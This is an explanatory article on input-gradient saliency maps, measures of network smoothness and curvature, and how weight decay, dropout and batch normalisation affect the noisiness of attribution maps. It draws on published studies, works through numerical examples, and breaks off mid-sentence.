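# How batch normalisation, dropout and weight decay affect the smoothness of neural networks and the clarity of their input gradients

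## What are input gradients, smoothness and the three regularisers?

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of numbers, the input features (here the brightness of each pixel), and returns one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of one network output with respect to each input feature, at a given input. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The same definition applies to networks that take in DNA bases or laboratory measurements.

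An attribution map gives each input feature a score meant to show how much it mattered to the output. Researchers often make one from the input gradient, called a saliency map, which needs only one backward pass through the network. Saliency maps are noisy, however. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed that they often highlight pixels that look randomly selected to a human eye.

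A regulariser is anything added to training that favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. Weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation are three of the most common, used mainly to improve predictions on new data or to speed up training. If they also make the learned function smoother, they might make saliency maps cleaner as a side effect. Whether they do depends a good deal on what "smoother" and "cleaner" mean, and researchers use both words in several ways.

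### Why a gradient can serve as an explanation

Consider a linear model with three features:

$$S(x) = 2x_1 + 0x_2 - x_3$$

The model's input gradient is (2, 0, −1) at every input. Raising the first feature by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, changing the second has no effect, and raising the third by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1. Because the gradient is the same everywhere, it describes exactly how the score responds to any change in the features.

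Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model of this kind and extended the idea to deep networks. A deep network's score is a highly non-linear function of the pixels, but near a particular image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, $S(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where $w$ is the input gradient at $I_0$. A saliency map therefore relies on a linear model of the network that holds only near that image. Simonyan and colleagues also took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the colour channels. Under that convention, the third feature above would score 1, and the viewer would not learn that it counts against the class.

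They differentiated the logit rather than the probability. A probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, and optimising the probability gave poorer pictures when they generated images to typify a class. However, adding the same function of the input to every logit changes every logit's gradient while leaving all the probabilities unchanged. For this reason, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, used gradients of the loss (the quantity that training minimises), which depend on the logits only through the probabilities.

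Even in a linear model, the output's sensitivity to an input, which the gradient measures, can differ from that input's contribution to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, and it is almost ten times larger for the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000, so the ranking reverses. Several popular attribution methods are designed to measure contribution rather than sensitivity.

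Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, as in the investment example. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which averages the input gradient along the straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. SmoothGrad averages the input gradients of many noisy copies of an input in a trained network.

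Integrated gradients was designed for cases where a feature affects the output but its gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of $x = 0$. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance. Here the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which equals the change in output. The method's attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

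SmoothGrad reduces the noise in a gradient map by averaging the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues found that added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. SmoothGrad changes the map but not the network, so a cleaner SmoothGrad map is not evidence of a smoother network.

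### What "smooth" can mean

A "smooth" function usually means one with a small slope. For a network with several outputs, the derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per input feature. Its norm measures how steep the function is at a point. The usual choice is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the three-feature model, it is √5, or about 2.24.

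There are two common ways to go from one point to a single number for the whole function. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere in the input space. Geometric complexity, which Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, proposed, is the squared norm of the logits' Jacobian, averaged over the data:

$$\mathrm{GC} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \|\nabla_x f(x)\|_F^2$$

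Here $D$ is the dataset and $f$ is the network up to its logits. For a linear model, the geometric complexity is the sum of the squared weights, whatever the data. In the example, it is 5.

A small Lipschitz constant forces the geometric complexity to be small, but Dherin and colleagues point out that a network can have low geometric complexity and a high Lipschitz constant if it is steep only where there are no training data. For example, a network's output might change slowly around every photograph but sharply somewhere among images of pure static. Since people draw saliency maps for real photographs, that steep region would hardly affect the maps, and geometric complexity seems the more relevant measure. It is also more practical, because it can be computed exactly from a network and a dataset, while only loose upper bounds are available for the Lipschitz constant of a neural network.

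A function can also be called smooth if its slope changes slowly. Curvature is how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves, and researchers usually measure it by the norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has zero curvature however steep it is. The Hessian can be misleading for the many networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive values on and replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, so its Hessian is zero inside each piece and undefined at the borders, where the gradient jumps. The second derivative at a point can therefore be zero even when the gradient changes a lot over short distances. Srinivas and colleagues avoid this problem by using the softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU with a parameter that sets how sharp the bend is.

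In the third usage, "smooth" describes the saliency map, which looks smooth if neighbouring pixels have similar values. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that one could train for this directly by penalising large differences between the derivatives with respect to adjacent pixels. This kind of smoothness depends on how the entries of a single gradient vector are arranged, whereas slope and curvature do not depend on which pixels are adjacent. For example, a linear model of an image with a tiny, independently random weight on every pixel has a small slope and zero curvature, but its saliency map looks like television static. This kind of smoothness has no meaning for a table of blood measurements, where the order of the columns is arbitrary.

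Scale is a further complication. Multiplying all the logits of a network by two doubles the slope but doesn't change the predicted class for any input, since the largest logit is still the largest. A map on a colour scale also stays the same, because it normally shows values relative to the largest one. For the three-feature model, treated as a network with a single logit, the figures are as follows.

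| Quantity | Original model | After doubling the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (2, 0, −1) | (4, 0, −2) |
| Jacobian norm | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Lipschitz constant | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Geometric complexity | 5 | 20 |
| Hessian norm | 0 | 0 (it doubles in a curved model) |
| Map divided by its largest entry | (1, 0, −0.5) | (1, 0, −0.5) |

A lower Jacobian norm does not necessarily mean a clearer gradient map, because the training method may only have shrunk the logits. The Hessian norm also shrinks when the logits do. Srinivas and colleagues therefore propose normalised curvature, which is the Hessian norm divided by the sum of the gradient norm and a small constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling the logits leaves it practically unchanged, and it is low for functions that are steep but nearly straight.

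Measured smoothness also depends on whether the slope is that of the logits or the probabilities. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probability of the first class is 0.88. Doubling the logits doubles their slope and raises the probability to 0.98, but the slope of the probability at that input falls to about a third of what it was, because softmax flattens out near 1. Two studies of the same pair of networks could therefore disagree about which is smoother if one measured logits and the other measured probabilities.

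### Weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation

Plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training networks, takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient $g_t$ of the loss with respect to the weights $\theta_t$, and moves the weights a short way downhill. (This gradient is with respect to the weights and not the input.) Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each of these steps:

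$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, a weight loses a thousandth of its size per step, and a weight that the loss did nothing to maintain would fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value after a thousand steps.

With plain gradient descent this is the same as adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, the so-called L2 penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove the equivalence and show that it breaks down for Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales each weight's step down according to how large that weight's gradients have recently been. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam scales down the shrinkage as well, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the rest. Their remedy,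 AdamW, keeps the decay outside the scaling:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta_t$$

Here $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical $\lambda$ for training large language models. Popular software libraries have also called the L2 penalty "weight decay", so two experiments that report weight decay with the same $\lambda$ may have used different update rules.

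Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced it so that no unit could rely on particular other units being present. In the notation of the fuller account, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, each unit's output $y_j$ becomes

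$$\tilde y_j = r_j\, y_j, \qquad r_j = 1 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

with a fresh draw for every training example. Note that $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit; many other works quote the probability of dropping it. At test time every unit is present, and its outgoing weights are multiplied by $p$ to compensate. If a unit has output 3, outgoing weight 2 and $p = 0.5$, then in training it sends on either 6 or 0, for an average of 3, and at test time the weight becomes 1 and the unit always sends on 3.

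We can think of dropout as training a huge number of thinned networks that share their weights, and averaging their predictions. For a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units and a softmax output, the test-time network computes exactly the geometric mean of the predictions of all $2^N$ thinned networks. In deeper networks the averaging is only approximate, but it works well in practice. On the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best published result for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 with dropout, but they also capped the size of each unit's incoming weights, so dropout may not account for all of the improvement.

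Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and variance, computed over the current batch in training and fixed afterwards. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed it chiefly to speed up training, and matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in 14 times fewer steps. That it also acts as a regulariser was a welcome extra. For a unit that takes the values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ on a batch of $m$ examples with mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$, the transform is

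$$\hat x_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma \hat x_i + \beta$$

For example, the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have mean 5 and variance 5, so normalisation turns them into roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training also learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ for each unit. These parameters keep normalisation from restricting what the layer can represent, because the layer can use them to undo the normalisation if that works best.

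During training, then, the output for one image depends on which other images happen to share its batch. That would be awkward for predictions and for saliency maps alike. After training, Ioffe and Szegedy replace the batch statistics with fixed estimates for the whole training population, and in practice, as *Batch Renormalization* (2017) notes, these are usually moving averages collected along the way. The transform is then the same linear function for every input:

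$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}}\,x + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}}\right)$$

Batch normalisation usually comes directly after a layer's weights and before the non-linearity, so it can be merged into those weights once training is finished. Dropout and weight decay are also absent from the finished network, except for their effect on the weights. A regulariser can therefore affect a finished network's saliency maps only through the function defined by its weights, including the merged scales and shifts.

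### How researchers judge a map

There is no agreed measure of a good attribution map. Researchers rely on four kinds of evidence.

Stability is how little an attribution map changes when the input changes slightly. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) treat it as a basic requirement, as long as the change does not affect the network's decision. It is easy to measure, but a map that is identical for every input would get a perfect score and explain nothing. Stability is also closely tied to curvature. If the input gradient changes slowly as the input changes, the saliency map is stable almost by definition, so we should expect a method that lowers curvature to do well on stability.

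Measuring a map's agreement with ground truth requires data in which the features that determine the label are known. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that uses photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in the corner. The experimenter controls how often the caption is wrong. When it is always right, a network can be expected to rely on it, and a good map should highlight it; when it is often wrong, a good map should not. However, the experimenter knows only what determines the label and has to infer what the network has learned. If the caption and the object both indicate the label, a network may rely on either or both, and a map that shows this correctly could still score badly. Boxes that people draw around objects in ordinary photographs are a weaker substitute, because a network may also use features outside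 the box. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf also received attribution, and the leaf may well have helped the network to recognise the butterfly.

Faithfulness is how well an attribution map reflects what the network uses. The standard test removes the features that the map ranks highest and records how fast the score or the accuracy falls. Ancona and colleagues did this on an image of a handwritten zero, removing one pixel at a time, to compare integrated gradients with occlusion, which scores each pixel by blanking out that pixel alone. Occlusion did better for roughly the first 20 pixels and integrated gradients did better after that, so the better method depended on how many pixels they removed.

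A more serious problem is that an image with patches blanked out is unlike anything in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce a case in which a common image network classified such a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle. The drop in score then reflects the pattern of the patches and not the loss of the worm. Retraining the network on the altered images avoids this, but it produces a different network from the one the map was meant to explain. A test that needs less computation is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend much on what the network learned, but a map that changes may still be wrong.

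The oldest approach, still very common, is to have people look at the maps and say which are better. Ancona and colleagues object that people favour maps that match their own expectations, and so penalise a method that correctly shows a network relying on something odd. The objection is reasonable, because some maps that look excellent are nearly independent of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the saliency map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, draws crisp outlines of objects, but Mucsányi and colleagues report that the outlines remain after the weights are randomised. Multiplying the gradient by the input can mislead in a similar way, because a sharp edge in the photograph then appears in the map whether or not the gradient has an edge there.

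In a more demanding human test, people use the maps to perform a task. Mucsányi and colleagues describe one in which volunteers studied a network's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its output on new images. An explanation method's score is the volunteers' accuracy with explanations divided by their accuracy without them. This seems clearly better than asking which picture looks nicer, but it measures usefulness for a particular task. The methods that helped people most with huskies and wolves were not all the same as those that helped them most with classifying leaves.

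## Why are input gradients noisy in networks that predict well?

Training adjusts a network's outputs on the training examples. The usual loss depends on those outputs and not on how steeply they change as the input moves, so a network can predict well and still have almost any input gradient. Suppose the correct output for an input $x$ is simply $x$, and a network has learned

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(500x)$$

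The output is never off by more than 0.01, but the slope is $1 + 5\cos(500x)$, which swings between −4 and 6 when the correct value is 1. Inputs only 0.0063 apart can have slopes of 6 and −4. The slope is negative at about 44 per cent of inputs. At these inputs, a small enough increase in $x$ lowers the output, although any increase of more than 0.02 raises it.

The wave would hardly affect test accuracy. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the predicted class depends on whether the output exceeds 0.5, the wave can change the prediction only for the 2 per cent of inputs within 0.01 of the threshold. But it raises the geometric complexity from 1 to 13.5.

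A wave of height $\epsilon$ and frequency $m$ changes the output by at most $\epsilon$ but the slope by up to $m\epsilon$, so a tiny wave can change the gradient a lot if its frequency is high enough. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, apply this to a network with $D$ input features, where the loss changes by at most $\epsilon$ but the changes in its derivatives can add up to $m\epsilon D$. They also point out that the loss and its gradient are both close to zero when a network is confident and correct, so even a little noise can swamp the gradient.

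### Adding the same function to every logit

Logit gradients have the further freedom mentioned earlier, that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret prove this for an arbitrary function $g(x)$, which need not be small or change quickly. If we add it to every logit $f_i(x)$, the softmax probability of class $i$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

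which is exactly what it was before. The loss and the accuracy therefore stay the same, but every logit's gradient changes by $\nabla g(x)$. For example, take two classes with logits $2x_1$ and $-2x_1$, and add $10x_2$ to both. The gradient of the first logit goes from (2, 0) to (2, 10). The second feature now dominates the saliency map, though it has no effect on the probability of either class.

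*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps made from the logits tended to highlight the upper left corner of the image whatever the class, while those made from the probabilities did not change.

The argument uses a network altered on purpose, and doesn't show that ordinary training adds a harmful $g$. Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why logit gradients have as much structure as they do if they can be anything. They suggest that the logits of an ordinary classifier also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that made this implicit model better or worse. The ordinary network reached 78.0 per cent accuracy. The penalty meant to improve the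 implicit model gave visibly clearer gradients but lowered accuracy to 72.2 per cent. The network trained with the penalty meant to damage it had the noisiest gradients, yet was more accurate than the one with clearer gradients, at 74.9 per cent.

### Is the noise real sensitivity?

A noisy saliency map may accurately show that the network responds to scattered pixels. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, list this among the existing explanations, along with meaningless jumps in the gradient and saturation, in which an important feature has a small gradient because the score has flattened out. To test the first explanation, they replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. The patch had no relation to the label, and accuracy did not change significantly, but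 the saliency maps were still non-zero on the patch.

Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that a network can remain sensitive to features that carry no information about the label. Training removes this sensitivity only to the extent that the sensitivity raises the loss, and a small response to random pixels may rarely change a prediction. Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful, but that seems too strong, because a non-zero derivative means that the logit does change when the patch changes.

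In a second test, on 100 correctly classified images, Kim and colleagues blanked out units inside the network that corresponded to either the object or the background. Blanking out the object's units affected the decision much more. Yet the network seemed to pass both kinds of feature through its layers at similar rates, though Kim and colleagues judged this by eye rather than measuring it.

### Kinks and depth

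A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input gradient can jump when a small change in the image switches a unit on or off.

In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) measured how far an image is from the nearest point where a ReLU unit switches on or off. This distance is the smallest value of $|z| / \|\nabla_x z\|$ over all units, where $z$ is a unit's value before the ReLU and $\nabla_x z$ is the gradient of that value with respect to the image. They trained a four-layer network on MNIST digits to 98 per cent accuracy. Each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different linear region, and the median distance to the nearest switch was only 0.0006. A short distance does not by itself mean that the gradient is noisy, because switching one unit among many may change the gradient little.

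Better evidence comes from replacing the ReLU with the softplus, a rounded version without the kink. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks that differed only in which of the two they used. They measured the graininess of a gradient map by its expected frequency, which is higher when more of the map is fine detail. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, the expected frequency was 0.390 with the ReLU and 0.202 with a strongly rounded softplus. Applying SmoothGrad to the ReLU network lowered it only to 0.286.

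Two features of the design make this result more convincing. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a set validation accuracy for each dataset, so a large gap in accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference. They also ranked the pixels before measuring frequency, so that smaller logits could not produce a lower score. The trend held on each of three datasets when averaged over ten random seeds. However, the networks had no batch normalisation, so the size of the effect may differ in the networks people normally use.

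Depth may make the jumps worse. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied untrained networks with one input number, one output number and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer. They computed the input gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

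The gradient is a sum over the paths from the input to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is active, and nothing otherwise. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are active for a typical input, and a quarter are active for both inputs of a typical pair. So, of the paths that are active for one input, half are also active for the other after one layer, a quarter after two, and $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers. In an untrained network, the products of weights along different paths are uncorrelated, so only the shared paths make the two gradients similar. The correlation between the gradients is therefore also $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 at ten layers.

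Gradients shatter much less in residual networks, which add each block's input to its output through a skip connection. In residual networks with batch normalisation (which makes shattering worse in plain networks), the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$ with depth $L$. For 100 layers, the theory gives a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled down to a tenth. On CIFAR-10, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the similarity between different images' gradients quickly disappeared with depth in plain networks but was still visible at 50 layers in residual networks.

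It is less clear how much shattering contributes to the noise in trained networks. The analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues covers only untrained networks, and they expect shattering to decrease during training. It also concerns how gradients differ between inputs, whereas a saliency map shows how the gradient for one input differs between pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that varying the depth of their trained networks had little effect on how quickly fine detail died away in the maps.

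### Directions the data never take

Real inputs usually fill only a thin part of the input space, often called the data manifold. If two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, the functions $x_1$, $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $100x_1 - 99x_2$ give identical outputs on every training and test example, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (100, −99). More data of the same kind would not distinguish between them. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves a general version, in which a second classifier behaves identically on the data but has arbitrarily different explanation maps.

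Nobody can write down exactly where the manifold of photographs lies, but we partly know where the manifold of DNA sequences lies. Networks usually receive each position in a sequence as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the others. The four numbers always add up to one, which confines them to a flat surface called a simplex. A network can therefore add any multiple of (sum − 1) to its output without changing its predictions, and this adds the same constant to all four derivatives.

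Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this component by subtracting the mean of the four derivatives from each of them:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b} G_{l,b}$$

where $l$ is the position and $a$ the base. For example, the gradient (3, 1, 2, 2) seems to show that all four bases raise the output. But a position must hold exactly one base, so only the differences between the derivatives matter, and the corrected gradient is (1, −1, 0, 0). The original gradient points about 70 degrees away from the simplex.

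Majdandzic and colleagues measured how common such angles are, using 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 bases with planted protein-binding patterns that were already known. They trained each of four convolutional networks 50 times from different initial weights. The gradient was more than 30 degrees off the simplex at about 20 to 40 per cent of positions, more than 45 degrees off at 10 to 20 per cent, and more than 60 degrees off at 5 to 15 per cent. Subtracting the mean consistently brought the maps closer to the planted patterns. This correction does not change the network or its predictions, so the noise it removes could not have shown up in test performance.

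Larger initial weights produced more of this noise, which suggests that some of it is left over from before training. The networks also had batch normalisation, dropout and a very weak L2 penalty, so combining all three regularisers doesn't guarantee clean gradients. But the networks weren't compared with unregularised ones, which might have been noisier still.

### Random initial weights and batch order

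If the data leave the gradient partly undetermined, networks that differ only in their random choices during training should have different gradients. For *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on Imagenette, varying the initial weights and the order of the training batches. The copies' validation accuracies ranged from 87.4 to 89.1 per cent.

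For each image, they computed the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of every pixel's gradient across the 30 networks, and defined the signal-to-noise ratio as

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the part the networks have in common (the signal) is as large as the typical deviation from it (the noise). The average ratio was 0.59, so the noise was about 70 per cent larger than the signal. Across three architectures and two datasets, the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. For some images, such as one of a golf ball, the region that a single network's map highlighted barely overlapped with the region in the average map. The ratio was no higher for images that the networks classified more confidently.

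To separate the effects of initial weights and batch order, Woerl and colleagues trained another set of networks that all started from the same weights. The ratio was 0.830, compared with 0.694 when the initial weights varied, so batch order alone still causes a good deal of variation. The increase may even overstate the role of initial weights, because anything the shared starting weights contribute to all the maps counts as signal.

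They also trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using 20 for each design. Wider layers raised the ratio, and extra depth lowered it. Adding ReLU units or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch, lowered it sharply. This fits with kinks being part of the problem, but replacing the ReLU with the softplus in VGG19 made no qualitative difference. Mehrpanah and colleagues found a large benefit from the same kind of change, but they measured the graininess of individual maps. Networks with rounded units could well give smooth maps that still differ from one network to the next.

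Averaging the maps of 30 networks reduces this noise by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. SmoothGrad reduces it much less, because it averages over inputs to one network. It gave a ratio of 0.68 when applied on top of integrated gradients in the ResNet18 networks.

Whether this variation counts as noise depends on what the map is for. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of a dog, and each map may accurately show what its own network uses. The variation is a problem mainly for people who want to learn from the map about dogs or, as Woerl and colleagues have in mind, about which features of a tissue sample predict a disease. The variation can be extreme when data are scarce. In *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a study of heat stress in corals, the initial weights influenced which features the saliency ranking selected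 more than the training samples did.

### How curvature limits changes in the map

The sine example has noisy gradients because its slope changes very quickly. Curvature measures this rate of change and sets an upper limit on how much a gradient map can change between two inputs. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues derive this limit for a twice-differentiable network output $f$ in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

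Let $\gamma(t)$ be a path that starts at the input $x$ when $t = 0$ and reaches another input $x'$ when $t = 1$. At each point on the path, the gradient changes at a rate equal to the Hessian $H$ multiplied by the velocity $\gamma'(t)$. Adding up these changes along the path gives the total change:

$$\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)\,dt$$

The norm of an integral is at most the integral of the norm, and the norm of a matrix times a vector is at most the product of their norms. If $H_{\max}$ is the largest Hessian norm on the path, then

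$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \int_0^1 \|H(\gamma(t))\|\,\|\gamma'(t)\|\,dt \le H_{\max} \times \text{length of the path}$$

The limit is tightest for a short path through a region of low curvature, and the length of a straight path is the distance between the inputs. In the sine example, the second derivative is $-2500\sin(500x)$, so $H_{\max}$ is 2,500. The slope can therefore change by at most about 15.7 between two inputs 0.0063 apart, and the largest actual change is 10.

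The formula does not apply directly to ReLU networks because they have kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues extend it by treating each kink as an infinitely narrow spike of curvature. They also bound the curvature in terms of the size of the weights, so weight decay may reduce the curvature by shrinking the weights.

Their measurements suggest that the instability matters in practice. They added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of the pixel range. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the correlation between the original and new explanation maps fell substantially.

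The bound covers only changes in a map, not its appearance. Adding $10x_2$ to every logit adds no curvature, and neither does adding a multiple of (sum − 1) to the output of a DNA network, but both add the same error to the gradient at every input. A regulariser that lowers curvature should make maps more stable, but it is not guaranteed to remove these constant errors or make separately trained networks agree.

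### Cleaner gradients at the same accuracy

Many functions with nearly the same predictions have very different gradients, so a regulariser might replace a noisy function with a cleaner one without losing much accuracy. A penalty on the squared slope would favour $x$ over $x + 0.01\sin(500x)$, although their outputs differ by at most 0.01. If two features are always equal, a penalty on the squared weights of a linear model would favour $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ over $100x_1 - 99x_2$, although their outputs are identical. Weight decay should also discourage adding $10x_2$ to every logit, because the extra weights increase the penalty without reducing the loss.

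Lee and colleagues provide some direct evidence that this can happen in trained networks. They added a penalty that pushes the switches of ReLU units away from the training images. On MNIST, the penalty raised the median distance to the nearest switch from 0.0006 to 0.0092, while accuracy stayed at 98 per cent. The benefit was much smaller for an 18-layer residual network on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes. When they made small random changes to the images, the median change in the gradient was only about 6 per cent lower with the penalty. Accuracy was again almost identical, at 80.8 and 80.7 per cent.

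A regulariser won't necessarily remove the noise from input gradients. ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, has batch normalisation throughout, but *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that its saliency map is still noisy after ordinary training on ImageNet. A regulariser should help only if it penalises something that functions with noisy gradients have and those with cleaner gradients lack, such as large weights, steep slopes or high curvature. Such a regulariser should make the gradients clearer with hardly any change in test accuracy.

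## How does weight decay change the function and its gradients?

In a ReLU network, weight decay affects saliency maps through the weights. A saliency map shows derivatives with respect to the input, and the derivative at any input is a product of the weight matrices with some of their rows set to zero.

### The slope as a product of weight matrices

For a given input, a ReLU layer multiplies what it receives by a weight matrix $W$ and then by a diagonal matrix $P$, which has a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Dherin and colleagues use this to write a network with $l$ layers, in the neighbourhood of an input $x$, as

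$$y = P_l W_l \cdots P_1 W_1\, x + c$$

where the constant $c$ collects the effects of the biases. The Jacobian at $x$ is then $P_l W_l \cdots P_1 W_1$.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, one linear output and no biases, with weights

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the input (1, 1), the hidden units have values 3 and 2. Both are active, so the input gradient is $W_2 W_1 = (7, 0)$. At (0, 1), the values are 2 and −1, so the second unit is off and the gradient is (1, 2).

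The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and multiplying by a $P$ matrix cannot increase it. This gives an upper limit on the slope:

$$\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_F \le \|W_1\|_F\, \|W_2\|_F \cdots \|W_l\|_F$$

In the example the two norms are 3.87 and 2.24, so the limit is 8.66, and the actual slopes are 7 and 2.24.

Weight decay penalises the sum of the layers' squared norms, and limiting this sum also limits the product of the norms. If the squared norms of $l$ layers add up to $R$, the product of the norms is at most $(R/l)^{l/2}$. In a six-layer network, halving $R$ divides this limit by eight.

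However, this only limits how steep the network can be. The actual slope also depends on which units are active and how the weight matrices line up, so it could rise while the weights shrink. We have to measure trained networks to find out whether it does.

Dherin and colleagues measured geometric complexity in two kinds of network trained with an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a coefficient, to the loss. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with coefficients between 0 and 0.1, using three random seeds per setting. They also trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers of 500 units on MNIST, with coefficients between 0 and 0.0005 and five seeds per setting. Geometric complexity fell in both networks as the penalty got stronger. The MNIST network is the better test of the argument above, because ResNet18 contains batch normalisation, which changes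 how the size of a weight affects the function.

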